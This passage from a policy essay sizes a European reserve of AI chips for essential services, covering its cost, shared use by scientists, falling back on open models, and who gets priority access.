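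(200 ÷ 168) × 1,814 × 3 ≈ 6,500 chips.

Another 2,000 chips for testing and adapting models would bring the total to 8,500, about a third of JUPITER. Renting that many at $2 per chip per hour would cost about $150 million a year. If the workers used AI agents that needed ten times as many tokens, the reserve would have to grow to about 67,000 chips, nearly three times the size of JUPITER. Europe's existing machines could supply 8,500 chips, but 67,000 would need something like a gigafactory. Larger models would raise both figures.

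Scientists could use the otherwise idle chips on the understanding that essential services might take over within hours, much as Britain's terms allow on Isambard-AI. The members would also need a suitable model tested and ready to run. No number of chips would have restored Fable 5 in June 2026, but the members could have run an open model instead, quite possibly a Chinese one, with somewhat weaker results.

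Such a reserve would cope well with an interruption of 18 days. If the United States refused to sell new chips, the reserve would last until its existing ones wore out or became too slow, perhaps five years. That is long enough to negotiate but probably not to build an independent chip industry, so "reversible" is too strong a word for that case. García-Herrero and Dutta advise governments to agree on the rules before they build anything. For a reserve, the hardest rule to agree on would be whose hospitals get access first, since every member might need the same chips in the same week.
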